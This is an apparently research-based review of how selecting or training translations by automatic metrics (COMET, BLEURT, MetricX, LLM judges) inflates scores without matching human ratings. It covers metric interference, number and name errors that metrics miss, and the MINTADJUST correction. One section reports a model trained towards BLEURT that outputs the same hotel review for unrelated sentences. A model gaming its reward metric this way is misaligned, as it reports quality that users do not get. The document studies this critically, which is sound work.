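The automatic scores in Kovacs and colleagues' study conflicted, and only human ratings could settle which were right. If quality had improved as much as the MetricX scores indicated, the difference should have been easy to see over 400 segments. Instead, the human ratings showed no general improvement over greedy decoding when translations were selected by a single metric. Where the selected translations were significantly worse, it was mainly because they misstated the source (accuracy errors).

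In one example, "not yet shipped" became "not in stock". Both phrases are fluent and plausible in a message from an online shop, so a reader who can't see the source has no reason to suspect a mistake. The error may lead a customer to cancel the order instead of waiting for the parcel.

MQM counts a major error as 5 points, so one extra major error in every five or six segments would cancel the 0.92-point gain that MetricX predicted, even if that gain were real.

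Only one rater scored each item in the study, so personal standards could affect the result. A rater who is strict about accuracy and relaxed about style would favour greedy output if selection improves style but reduces accuracy. All the translations also came from one generator and from pools of 128, so the results may not hold for a weaker model or a different way of sampling.

Still, the human ratings are much better evidence of quality than the rise in XCOMET-XXL. Learned metrics overestimated the quality of the selected translations relative to the human ratings, even when a different learned metric was used to select them. This is a case of metric interference.

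### Earlier studies were already mixed

Two earlier studies are often cited as evidence that people prefer metric-selected translations. Both used beam search as the baseline, and their generators were conventional translation models, much smaller than Gemini.

Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per sentence and had nine professional translators rate the results with MQM. These are the English–German figures:

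| Selected by | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | MQM error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.855 |
| chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.139 |
| YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.445 |
| BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.571 |
| BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.661 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.388 |

Both versions of BLEURT gave a significant improvement. The newer one cut the error score by 0.37 points, or about one fewer minor error in every three segments. Selecting with YiSi, which uses BERT to compare the meanings of words, made translations worse.

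Selecting by BLEURT produced better translations than beam search in this experiment, but BLEURT's scores greatly exaggerated how good they were. BLEURT v0.2 scored its own selections at 79.0 and the human translation at 75.6, although the raters found less than a quarter as much error in the human translation.

MBR decoding compares each candidate with other candidates instead of a reference, and this substitution worked well. When Freitag and colleagues ranked all 1,000 candidates by BLEURT against a real human reference, MBR decoding's choice had a median rank of 8, compared with 181 for the beam-search output. The remaining risk was mostly that BLEURT scores would not match human judgments.

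QE re-ranking did worse than beam search in the same study. In a smaller comparison, professional translators rated translations from 0 to 6. Beam search scored 4.47 and MBR decoding with BLEURT scored 4.67, while re-ranking with two versions of COMET-QE, an early reference-free metric, scored 4.05 and 3.44. Some of the translations selected by re-ranking had crucial errors or were unrelated to the source. MBR decoding is less likely to select such outliers.

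The other study, *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, compared several ways of choosing translations from two large and two small generators. Fernandes and colleagues suspected that gains on learned metrics might be spurious, so they asked people to rate translations from 1 to 5. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over beam search.

| Method | English–German, large | English–Russian, large | English–German, small | English–French, small |
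|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Re-ranking by COMET-QE | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Tuned re-ranking | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| Tuned re-ranking, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |

In all four tests, human raters scored translations re-ranked by COMET-QE alone below those from beam search, even though re-ranking raised COMET each time. For English–Russian, COMET rose from 0.536 to 0.621 while the human rating fell from 3.62 to 3.25. MBR decoding with COMET gave significant gains only with the small generators.

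The most reliable methods didn't depend on a single metric. The tuned re-ranker combined four QE scores with the generator's own probability, with weights chosen to maximize COMET on separate data.

An MQM evaluation of the large generators gave similar results. It weighted minor, major and critical errors by 1, 5 and 10 and converted them into a score on which higher is better. In English–German, re-ranking by COMET-QE increased major errors from 139 to 204, and MBR decoding increased them to 161. The tuned re-ranker reduced them to 109, though its overall score was not significantly better. In English–Russian, MBR decoding raised the score from 79.8 to 83.7, which was not a significant improvement, and the tuned re-ranker raised it significantly, to 86.0.

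The contrast with Kovacs and colleagues is therefore smaller than it first appears. Selection by one metric had already failed with COMET-QE and with large generators, and its clearest success was with BLEURT in English–German.

### Human ratings from 2025 and 2026

Two studies from 2025 found that people preferred the selected translations, but neither settles whether selection improves on a strong greedy translation.

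Tan and colleagues hired four bilingual annotators to rate English–Japanese translations using Error Span Annotation (ESA). For each of five sizes of Qwen2.5, they compared a single sample with the one that had the highest CometKiwi score out of 1,024, on 50 segments.

| Model size | Single sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.53 |
| 7 | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.76 |
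| 14 | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.62 |
| 32 | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.88 |
| 72 | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.16 |

Selection helped at every model size, and the selected translations from the largest model scored slightly above the human reference, at 73.49. CometKiwi was the only metric used for selection, so the improvement from selecting on a single QE metric carried over to human ratings. This result is much better than what COMET-QE had achieved three or four years earlier.

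The main problem is that the baseline is a single random sample, which probably makes the gain look larger than it would against greedy output. The BLEU scores also suggest this. For English–Chinese with the largest model, BLEU was 40.6 both for the single sample and for the best of 1,024, whereas Kovacs and colleagues saw large falls in BLEU from a greedy baseline. The comparison also covers only 50 segments, and the 7-billion-parameter model's single samples scored below those of the smaller model.

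In Tan and colleagues' ratings, the 3-billion-parameter model with selection beat single samples from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models but not from the two largest. These ratings don't fully support their claim that small models with selection consistently beat larger models without it.

*Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (Mohammed, Niculae and Zerva, 2025) compared a greedy baseline with MBR decoding, which chose among 50 samples by BLEU. The paper studied translation choices that depend on earlier sentences, such as a pronoun's gender or whether to address someone formally. Volunteers who were native or bilingual speakers compared 25 pairs of TED talk translations per language, without knowing which method had produced each translation.

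The volunteers generally preferred the selected version, especially when the two differed a lot in meaning. They also judged it better at handling all four kinds of context-dependent problem. For most languages, the translations came from TowerInstruct-13B, an earlier model related to the Tower model above.

However, TowerInstruct's greedy baseline was unusually poor. Selection raised the model's average BLEU on the TED talks from 21.0 to 33.0. The same procedure raised the score of Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, only from 26.7 to 27.9, and MBR decoding with BLEU did not improve translations from the newer Tower model that Pombal and colleagues tested. A 12-point gain suggests that greedy decoding sometimes failed badly, perhaps by producing incomplete or repetitive text. MBR decoding would easily avoid such failures if most samples were normal. The human study also included only passages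 with context-dependent problems, so its result may not apply to ordinary sentences.

Kanojia and colleagues' 2026 ratings compared selected translations with other competition entries, so they don't fill this gap. Some recent experiments have no human ratings. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025), for instance, reports no clear limit to the benefit of larger pools, but acknowledges that human evaluation is needed to find out how much of the gains came from overfitting to the metrics.

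### Have greedy translations become too fluent to improve?

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that their result differs from earlier ones because greedy translations have become fluent. Older generators often produced clumsy sentences, and selecting by a learned metric could replace them with smoother ones. Large language models already write smoothly, so selection improves fluency less, and this gain no longer outweighs the accuracy errors that selection introduces.

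The error counts of Freitag and colleagues suggest that this is only part of the explanation. If it were all of it, the older gains should have come mainly from fluency and style, but accuracy improved too. In English–German, selection by BLEURT cut major errors of awkward style from 66 to 46 and terms unsuited to the context from 151 to 98, but it also cut mistranslations from 70 to 58 and omissions from 18 to 7.

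In English–German, the translations chosen by Fernandes and colleagues' tuned re-ranker had fewer formality errors but more word-choice errors, which is close to the trade-off that Kovacs and colleagues describe. In English–Russian, the re-ranker roughly halved word-choice errors with almost no increase in other errors.

There is more support for a broader version of the explanation, that selection can add less when the baseline is better. In the German–English half of the study by Freitag and colleagues, beam search already had a lower error score than the human translation (0.345 compared with 0.447), partly because the human version contained serious mistakes. Selection by BLEURT lowered the score further, to 0.272, but the improvement wasn't significant. Fernandes and colleagues got significant gains from MBR decoding with their small generators but not with their large ones. The gains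 in the English–Japanese ratings also shrank from 16 or more points for the two smallest models to about 5 for the two largest.

Garcia Gilabert and colleagues looked at the same question sentence by sentence, using COMET-22 instead of human raters. They measured how uncertain the generator was about each next word while it produced its greedy translation. Sentences with more uncertainty gained more from a large pool, with a rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.69 for MBR decoding, depending on the generator, and 0.35 to 0.43 for QE re-ranking. The higher figures may be inflated because COMET-22 both guided MBR decoding and measured the gain. The gain was again measured against a random sample, which is likely to be worse when the generator is uncertain.

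Selection doesn't always help a weak generator, however. When Freitag and colleagues repeated their English–German experiment with a model a quarter of the size, MBR decoding with BLEURT reduced the human rating from 4.31 to 3.55. Fernandes and colleagues' small generators had benefited, but their candidates came from beam search rather than plain sampling, which produces more bad candidates. Selection therefore seems to help most when the default output has clear faults and the pool contains good alternatives.

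None of this explains why selection would make translations significantly worse. If greedy output left nothing to improve, selecting with a harmless metric would produce a tie. For selection to do worse, the selected outputs must include mistranslations that greedy decoding avoids. Sampling can produce these because it sometimes picks a less probable word, and 128 samples can include many fluent but wrong translations. Even a metric that agrees closely with human ratings on average may score the mistranslation "not in stock" above a correct translation.

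Better greedy output probably helps explain the disappointing results with Gemini, but the studies also differ in their metrics, baselines, languages and raters. Separating these causes would require the same raters to compare greedy and selected translations from both an old generator and a new one, with the same target metric for each.

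## Errors in names and numbers that a translation metric lets through

Selecting translations with a metric removes mistakes that lower the score but tends to leave in those that barely affect it, such as "not in stock" for "not yet shipped". Researchers can therefore test a metric by counting one kind of error in the translations selected with it and comparing that count with the counts for translations selected from the same pool with other metrics.

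Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) examined COMET in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They trained one model to translate from German to English and another to translate from English to German, then drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction. They ran MBR decoding on these samples with BLEU, chrF++ and two versions of COMET: COMET-20, trained to predict overall quality ratings, and COMET-21-MQM, trained to predict MQM scores.

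In one German sentence, a musician named Green leaves a band in 1970. MBR decoding with chrF++ kept the year, but with COMET it selected a translation with 1980 instead. In another case, President Tebboune became "Tebboene". MBR decoding selected such errors even though most of the samples had the right number or name.

To see how common this was, the researchers compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and the people's names with those in a human translation. The match score (F1) combines the share of the translation's items that appear in the other text with the share of the other text's items that appear in the translation. The researchers also checked every apparent number error by hand. The last column gives the genuine errors as a percentage of all numbers, for both directions together.

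| Selected by | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German | Genuine number errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | – |
| BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 | 4.4 |
| chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 | 4.6 |
| COMET-20 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 | 7.2 |
| COMET-21-MQM | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 16.6 |

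Selecting translations by COMET-21-MQM left in almost four times as many wrong numbers as selecting by BLEU. The evidence on names is less clear. Selecting by COMET-20 did as well on names as selecting by BLEU for translations into English, but much worse for translations into German. Some mismatches in names are harmless, since a second human translation matched the first on only 74% to 78% of names.

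Some of these errors could come from MBR decoding rather than from COMET itself, because COMET was not trained to use machine-made samples as references. The researchers therefore repeated the selection with two human translations as references. COMET-21-MQM's scores for numbers rose by about nine points in each translation direction, so the machine-made references had caused much of its trouble with numbers. COMET-20's scores hardly changed, which suggests a weakness in the metric itself.

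### The penalty for a wrong digit

A count of surviving errors can't fully isolate the metric's response, because a candidate with a wrong number may be better in other ways. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore took a correct human translation y, changed one detail to get y′, and compared the two with the same 100 samples:

penalty = s(y) − s(y′), where s(y) = (1/100) Σ u(x, y, y_j)

Here u is the metric, x is the source and y_j is one of the samples. Some changes added, removed or replaced a digit in a number, or a letter in a name or ordinary noun. Others replaced the whole number, name or noun. The metrics use different scales, so the penalties in this table are comparable only within a column.

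| What changed | COMET-20 | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 0.037 | 1.69 | 1.32 |
| A name | 0.068 | 1.70 | 2.31 |
| An ordinary noun | 0.232 | 1.05 | 1.41 |

COMET-20 penalized a damaged noun six times as much as a damaged number. Its scores for two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, three times the penalty for a damaged number. An ordinary difference in phrasing can therefore outweigh a wrong year and lead to the selection of the candidate that contains it.

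Even with better references, the metric penalized altered numbers less than altered nouns. When the researchers altered beam-search translations and compared them with two human references, the penalty was 0.068 for numbers and 0.360 for nouns.

### Retraining COMET on synthetic errors

COMET might miss these errors because it saw too few wrong numbers and names in training. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 damaged translations to the original 640,000 training examples and lowered the human rating attached to each damaged one. When they lowered the ratings by 0.8 points on a standardized scale, the largest reduction they tried, the average penalty for a wrong number rose from 0.037 to 0.393, slightly above the penalty for a wrong noun. The penalty for replacing a single digit was still smaller than the penalty for replacing a letter in a noun.

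The selected translations improved less than these penalties suggest. The number score rose from 90.3 to 92.7 into English and from 89.1 to 90.2 into German, still below the scores for BLEU in both directions. More synthetic data didn't help. The researchers suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers, and different rare names, in very similar ways, and that a little extra training can't easily change this.

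Retraining changed COMET's correlation with human ratings of whole systems by no more than 0.006 on average. A metric can thus become ten times as sensitive to wrong numbers with almost no change in the figure that researchers usually report for its quality. This is a good reason to also test metrics by using them to select outputs.

The experiment covers only one language pair and one family of metrics, and its small translation models probably made more number errors than a current system would. With a current system, there would be fewer of these errors for the metric to select, but the metric would be no better at detecting them.

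### Texts that score well for any source

Training a generator towards a metric can expose much stranger weaknesses. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used minimum risk training, which adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce

R(θ) = Σ P(ŷ | x; θ) × Δ(ŷ, y), summed over the training pairs (x, y) and the candidates ŷ for each

The loss Δ is smaller when the metric gives the candidate a better score against the reference y. The model can reduce R only by making high-scoring candidates more probable.

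When Yan and colleagues trained an English–German model to score higher on BLEURT, it began to translate unrelated sentences as a clumsy German hotel review praising the location and the helpful staff. It produced one version of the review 689 times in a test set of 3,003 sentences and a nearly identical version 386 times. The model's BLEURT score rose by 15%, while its BLEU score fell to zero. The researchers call this kind of output a universal translation because it scores well against any reference. The hotel review scored 0.897 even when the reference was the single letter "a".

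The training data contained many hotel reviews, which probably made this text easy for the model to reach. Training towards another metric, BARTScore, produced a German–English model that repeated "Mallorca!" over and over. Whether a model collapsed depended on both the metric and the language. Training towards BLEURT caused no collapse in the three directions into English. Training towards COMET caused none in any direction, but in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics*, Deguchi et al. (2026) searched directly for such a text and found one that outscored a real translation model's output on COMET.

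Re-ranking rarely reaches these texts because it leaves the generator's probabilities alone. If p is the probability that one sample has a given fault, the probability that a pool of N independent samples contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Re-ranking is most exposed to errors that the generator already makes fairly often. If each sample has a 1% chance of containing a particular wrong digit, 72% of pools of 128 samples will include that error. If a news sentence has a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming a hotel review, a pool of the same size will include the review about once in eight million sentences. Training can make such a rare output more common, because each small increase in its probability makes it more likely to appear among later candidates and gain probability again.

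MBR decoding offers little protection if a universal translation gets into the pool. The translation would score well against every other candidate, so the comparisons would not show it to be an outlier.

Newer metrics have comparable faults. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, report that MetricX predicted only 2.36 error points out of 25 for a Korean translation when the task called for Chinese, and 3.08 for an English paraphrase of the English source. When they trained models with such scores as the reward, the models ended up repeating the source in some language directions. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), training towards COMET or CometKiwi alone similarly led to vague paraphrases, copied source words and a rapid fall in BLEU. The wrong-language documents that Kanojia and colleagues found show that selection can also pick outputs with some of these faults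 when the pool contains them.

### Why a reference-free metric favours its own model's output

A translation model scores a possible output y for an input x, and decoding searches for the output with the best score. A reference-free metric also computes its score from x and y alone. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that such a metric is therefore equivalent to a translation model, whose own output is

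g(x) = argmax M(x, y), over all possible texts y

No translation can score higher than g(x), even if it is better. Re-ranking searches the pool for the translation that best approximates g(x). A reference-based metric is different because it uses a human translation, which contains information that the generator doesn't have.

Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a particular translation model. One German source says that a man isn't ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater", a bad hangover. "Kater" can also mean a tomcat. Prism-src gave the correct human translation −1.6 and gave a higher score, −0.4, to a translation in which the man "has only one powerful cat". A generator with similar training could easily make the same mistake, and re-ranking by Prism-src would then favour it.

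For COMET-QE the link is less direct, so Deutsch and colleagues tested it. They re-ranked beam-search candidates by COMET-QE and treated the top-ranked ones as approximations to g(x). In German–English, these scored 0.478 on COMET-QE, 38% above the best system in the 2019 WMT competition. They then used these translations in place of human references and measured how closely each competition system's output resembled them. This similarity correlated with the systems' COMET-QE scores at 0.92 on average, and the same test for Prism-src gave 0.95.

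The equivalence is a flaw in a metric only if g(x) is worse than other available translations, since even a perfect metric would favour a perfect translation. Deutsch and colleagues found that the outputs they optimized were often average or worse on reference-based metrics, but they had no human ratings to confirm this. The human ratings that Freitag's and Fernandes's teams collected do support the concern for COMET-QE, because people scored its selections below ordinary beam search. The correlations also compare whole systems, so they don't show how strong the bias is among candidates for one sentence.

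### Whether newer metrics catch a changed name

A metric that receives the source could use it to check names and numbers. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) measured how much three metrics rely on the source in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*. They took 6,902 good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with a sentence from another example.

| Metric | Original score | Wrong source | Wrong reference |
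|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 |

COMET's score barely fell when the source was unrelated to the translation. This is a problem for MBR decoding, because the stand-in references may contain wrong numbers and only the source is sure to have the right ones. XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24 responded strongly to both the source and the reference, so they should be better at catching such errors.

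*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) keeps the translation fixed and corrupts the reference in seven ways, for English into German, Chinese and Korean. Its violation rate is the share of segments in which the translation scores higher with the corrupted reference than with the clean one, so a good metric should have a rate near zero.

| Metric | Average of seven corruptions (%) | Changed names (%) | Unrelated language (%) |
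|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 15 | 98 | 0 |
| BERTScore | 15 | 95 | 0 |
| UniTE | 12 | 65 | 4 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 8 | 27 | 12 |
| MetricX-24 | 7 | 23 | 14 |

The newer learned metrics, XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24, were the most robust overall, but they were worse than chrF at detecting a reference in the wrong language. Changed names were the hardest corruption for every metric in the table to detect. When segments had the fewest changed names, the violation rate rose to 38% for XCOMET-XXL and 30% for MetricX-24.

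Kim and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that none of their eight metrics detects a changed name. The best two of the five metrics that use a reference missed the change in only about a quarter of segments, and this test can't measure the other three, which never use a reference.

The test data are also flawed. Changing a name leaves the rest of the reference unchanged, so it should hardly raise chrF, yet chrF rose by 43 points on average. In the published German example, the "changed name" version rewords the whole sentence and inserts the surname Weber, although the source mentions no person. If other corrupted references were also reworded, and happened to be closer to the translation, the new wording could raise the score even though each changed name lowered it. That would explain why chrF rose most, by 49 points, when the fewest names changed. The figures for changed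 names are therefore weak evidence of how any of these metrics responds to a wrong name alone.

*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found a similar gap by altering translations instead of references. XCOMET and MetricX-24 reliably gave lower scores to translations with mistranslated words, while COMET, chrF and BLEU did not. But no metric in the study reliably detected a wrong title or rank.

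## Translation systems that ranked first on metrics but not with human judges

Selecting translations by a metric can raise a system's average score and therefore its ranking. That ranking can be misleading, as WMT's yearly translation competitions show. The organizers score the entries with automatic metrics and then have people rate them. In 2024 and again in 2025, one system led nearly every language pair on metrics, but the human ratings did not confirm its lead.

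### The rankings of 2024 and 2025

The 2024 leader was a version of Tower-v2 with 70 billion parameters, ten times the size of the model in Pombal and colleagues' main experiments. It chose its translations using MBR decoding with COMET. It ranked first on metrics in all 11 language pairs, among 11 to 19 systems in each, but not with the human judges. For instance, they rated GPT-4 best in English–Chinese.

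The organizers' automatic ranking, AutoRank, combined MetricX and CometKiwi rather than using COMET itself. For N systems, AutoRank rescales each metric's average scores to run from 1 for the best system to N for the worst, then averages the results across metrics. Among 11 systems, one whose average score is midway between the best and the worst gets a 6, regardless of how many systems score above or below it. Tower-v2 had used neither metric to select its translations, so both were held out in the strict sense. But CometKiwi is closely related to COMET, and selecting by one learned metric often raises scores on others.

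*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the following year's 60 systems, 36 submitted by participants and 24 collected by the organizers from language models and online services. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair. However, professional annotators, who used ESA for most pairs, rated it considerably lower than the top systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall and won in 14 language pairs.

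Human judges rated Shy-hunyuan-MT the best system in the constrained track, which is for models whose developers release the weights (WMT's 2026 rules also require fewer than 20 billion parameters). It was in that track's winning group in 10 language pairs. Its high automatic scores were partly justified, because it was very good for its class, but they placed it above better systems from outside that class.

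Luck is a poor explanation for these systems ranking lower with human judges. The leader of any noisy ranking tends to drop in a second measurement, because luck helped to put it first, but luck would have put different systems first in different language pairs. Widening the set of metrics didn't solve the problem, since Shy-hunyuan-MT still led the 2025 automatic ranking, which included two language-model judges.

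Tower-v2 is more informative about re-ranking than Shy-hunyuan-MT because it is known to have selected its translations with COMET. A lead like Shy-hunyuan-MT's could come from re-ranking, from training towards a metric, or from both, and the rankings alone don't show which. Neither result shows that selection made the translations worse, because that would require human ratings of the same system with and without selection, and a competition compares different systems. MBR decoding may well have improved Tower-v2's translations, but by less than its scores implied.

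In 2025, the human reference translations reached the winning group in only six of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, reference-based metrics scored outputs by their closeness to a translation that people rated below the best machine output.

### Metric interference

Pombal and colleagues express metric interference as a change in a formula. Normally, a metric M scores the output h(x) of a system for source x, often against a reference r:

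q = M(x, h(x), r)

Under interference, the output also depends on a metric M′, which is M itself or a related metric:

q = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

The interference is direct when developers use M′ to choose among finished outputs, as in re-ranking and MBR decoding. It is indirect when M′ affects the model's weights, either because developers train the model to score well on M′ or because they use M′ to filter its training data.

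To study the indirect kind, the researchers trained four copies of Gemma-2B, a small language model, to translate. Each copy learned from 80,000 examples out of a pool of 10 million. One copy's examples were chosen at random, and each of the other three used the examples that a different QE metric scored highest. The table shows how the four models performed on English–Chinese.

| Training examples chosen by | chrF | CometKiwi | xCOMET (QE) | MetricX (QE, lower is better) |
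|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 24.36 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.13 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

On each QE metric, the top-scoring model is the one whose training data was selected with that metric, so the three metrics each point to a different filter as the best. The evidence that filtering helps at all is much clearer, because every filtered model scores above the model trained on randomly selected data on all three metrics, and two of the three filtered models also do so on chrF.

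### Sentences on which the metrics disagree

Direct interference produced sharper conflicts. For example, selecting the 7-billion-parameter Tower-v2's English–Chinese translations by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points but lowered BLEURT and chrF. According to a published conversion from score differences to human preferences, people should prefer a system with that COMET gain more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that interference probably makes this figure too high, because a COMET point gained by selection reflects less improvement in quality than one gained by building a better model.

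Researchers compared two kinds of improvement over a 7-billion-parameter model's greedy output. One was greedy output from a 70-billion-parameter model, which involved no selection by a metric. The other was the smaller model's output after selection by COMET. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences with the larger model, compared with 63% with selection.

The disagreements under selection are more informative than that drop, which looks modest. In about nine out of ten of them, COMET rose and chrF fell, whereas random error would have split them more evenly. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost two points on average.

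Selecting by BLEURT distorted COMET in a similar way, though less strongly. The two metrics' scores for individual translations have a correlation of 0.75, so some of what raises one will raise the other. Under selection by BLEURT, COMET's English–Chinese average fell slightly but was still too high relative to chrF. A researcher who saw only the system averages might have concluded that COMET was unaffected.

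Comparisons with chrF can't show which metric is wrong, because chrF also gives lower scores to good paraphrases. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that word-overlap metrics may be biased against selected translations, so they repeated the analysis with human scores from WMT's 2024 English–Chinese evaluation. GPT-4 served as the strong system that had not used COMET. They measured how far GPT-4 and Tower-v2 each outscored four weaker systems, once by COMET and once by the human ratings. COMET again overstated Tower-v2's advantage, and word-overlap bias can't explain this result because the comparison used human ratings instead of chrF.

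### Correcting the score with MINTADJUST

If selection disturbs the usual relationship between COMET and other metrics, the other metrics should make it possible to estimate what the COMET score would have been without selection. Pombal and colleagues built a correction on this idea, called MINTADJUST, which requires no human ratings.

The first step is to collect translations that COMET did not help to choose, such as Tower-v2's greedy output. Each one gets a COMET score and scores from four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. A regression model then learns to predict the COMET score from the other four:

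predicted COMET = f(chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET, MetricX)

The model f is a random forest that averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees, each at most four decisions deep. To evaluate the competing systems, the researchers compute the four other scores for every translation, pass them to f, and use its prediction in place of the real COMET score. They then rank the systems by their average predicted score.

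Suppose a selected translation has a COMET score of 90, but greedy translations with similar scores on the other four metrics usually get about 87. MINTADJUST would lower its score to 87. It removes the three extra points whether they come from an error in COMET that selection exploited or from a real improvement that the other metrics missed.

Its other weakness is that selecting by COMET also tends to raise CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, so f receives inflated scores and predicts too high a value. Pombal and colleagues accept this and hope that using a varied set of metrics will reduce the effect of each one's bias.

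They tested the method on the 11 language pairs of 2024, using only comparisons between Tower-v2 and another system. Their measure was soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, let p_h be the p-value from a test of whether people prefer the first system, and p_m the p-value from the same test on the metric's scores. Then

soft pairwise accuracy = average of (1 − |p_h − p_m|) over the pairs of systems

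A metric scores well if it ranks the systems as people do and with similar confidence. If human ratings give a p-value of 0.02 when comparing two systems and the metric gives 0.50, the metric scores 0.52 on that comparison. Ordinary accuracy would be either 0 or 1.

The strong systems in the table are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. AutoRank here combines the same four metrics MINTADJUST uses. The last column gives the share of individual comparisons with these systems in which the metric and the human raters rank the same translation higher.

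| Score | All systems | Strong systems | Single translations, strong systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 | 0.4328 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 | 0.4385 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 | 0.4510 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 | – |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 | 0.4458 |
| COMET, corrected by MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 | 0.4551 |

Over all systems, the correction raises accuracy by 0.0001, which is no improvement in practice. Among strong systems the gain is 0.0071. That comparison covers three opponents in each of 11 language pairs, less one missing system for Icelandic, or 32 pairs of systems. Added together, the gain comes to about a quarter of a single comparison. On single translations, the correction improves accuracy by about one percentage point. (The figures are below 50% partly because a tie in the human scores counts as a success only if the metric also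 has a tie.)

Pombal and colleagues put more weight on consistency. They ranked the scoring methods within each language pair and averaged the ranks. Among strong systems, MINTADJUST's average rank was 1.55 and uncorrected COMET's was 2.18. This is somewhat better evidence for the method, but the differences are tiny, which an average rank doesn't show.

The row for uncorrected COMET is perhaps more useful than the row for the correction. COMET did slightly better than MetricX, xCOMET and the AutoRank ensemble, even though Tower-v2's translations had been selected using COMET, which should have made it the worst metric for judging them. Replacing COMET with another learned metric gained nothing in this test, and replacing it with chrF made the ranking far worse.

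The gains were larger when the researchers changed the inputs. Soft pairwise accuracy over all systems reached 0.8656 when they used only reference-based metrics and trained f on the translations of all the other systems. Part of that gain comes from the choice of metrics, because a plain average of rescaled scores from the same metrics already reached 0.8457. The 0.8656 is also the best result from 18 versions of MINTADJUST tested on the same data, so selecting it by its score may overstate the gain. A test on another year's competition would show how much of the gain is real.

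MINTADJUST can also be hard to apply in practice, because it corrects one known metric and competition organizers may not know which metric an entrant used. If a team combined several metrics, or trained on one and re-ranked with another, the organizers would have no obvious score to correct and fewer unaffected metrics to use in the correction.

### Language-model judges as the target

Language-model judges work quite differently from COMET, so they might not share its biases. Pombal and colleagues used two of them to select Chinese–English translations. Prometheus 2 is a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to evaluate other models' output, and InstructScore is a judge built for translation. Higher scores are better in every column.

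| Selected by | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Selecting translations with either judge, Prometheus 2 or InstructScore, greatly raised that judge's own score, slightly raised the other's, and lowered both COMET and chrF. A researcher who selected with Prometheus 2 and checked only InstructScore would have reported that the improvement transferred, while one who checked only COMET would have reported that it didn't. Without human ratings of these translations, we can't tell which conclusion is right.

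A judge model that prefers its own output can also distort a ranking when nobody has used it for selection. A possible example appears in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models by Tencent's Hunyuan team. The team's main metric, TransRubric, averages the scores of two judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In its reasoning mode, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also had the highest TransRubric average across four benchmarks, 94.09, and the runner-up had 92.13. On a second metric, with an OpenAI model as the judge, it came fourth, though the top four were within 0.6 points of one another. The pattern fits self-preference but doesn't prove it, since the two metrics also use different instructions.

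The team intends to use TransRubric both to measure progress and to guide the development of its models. Pombal and colleagues call this interference, and it makes the models' TransRubric scores weaker evidence of quality than scores on a metric that was not used to develop the models.

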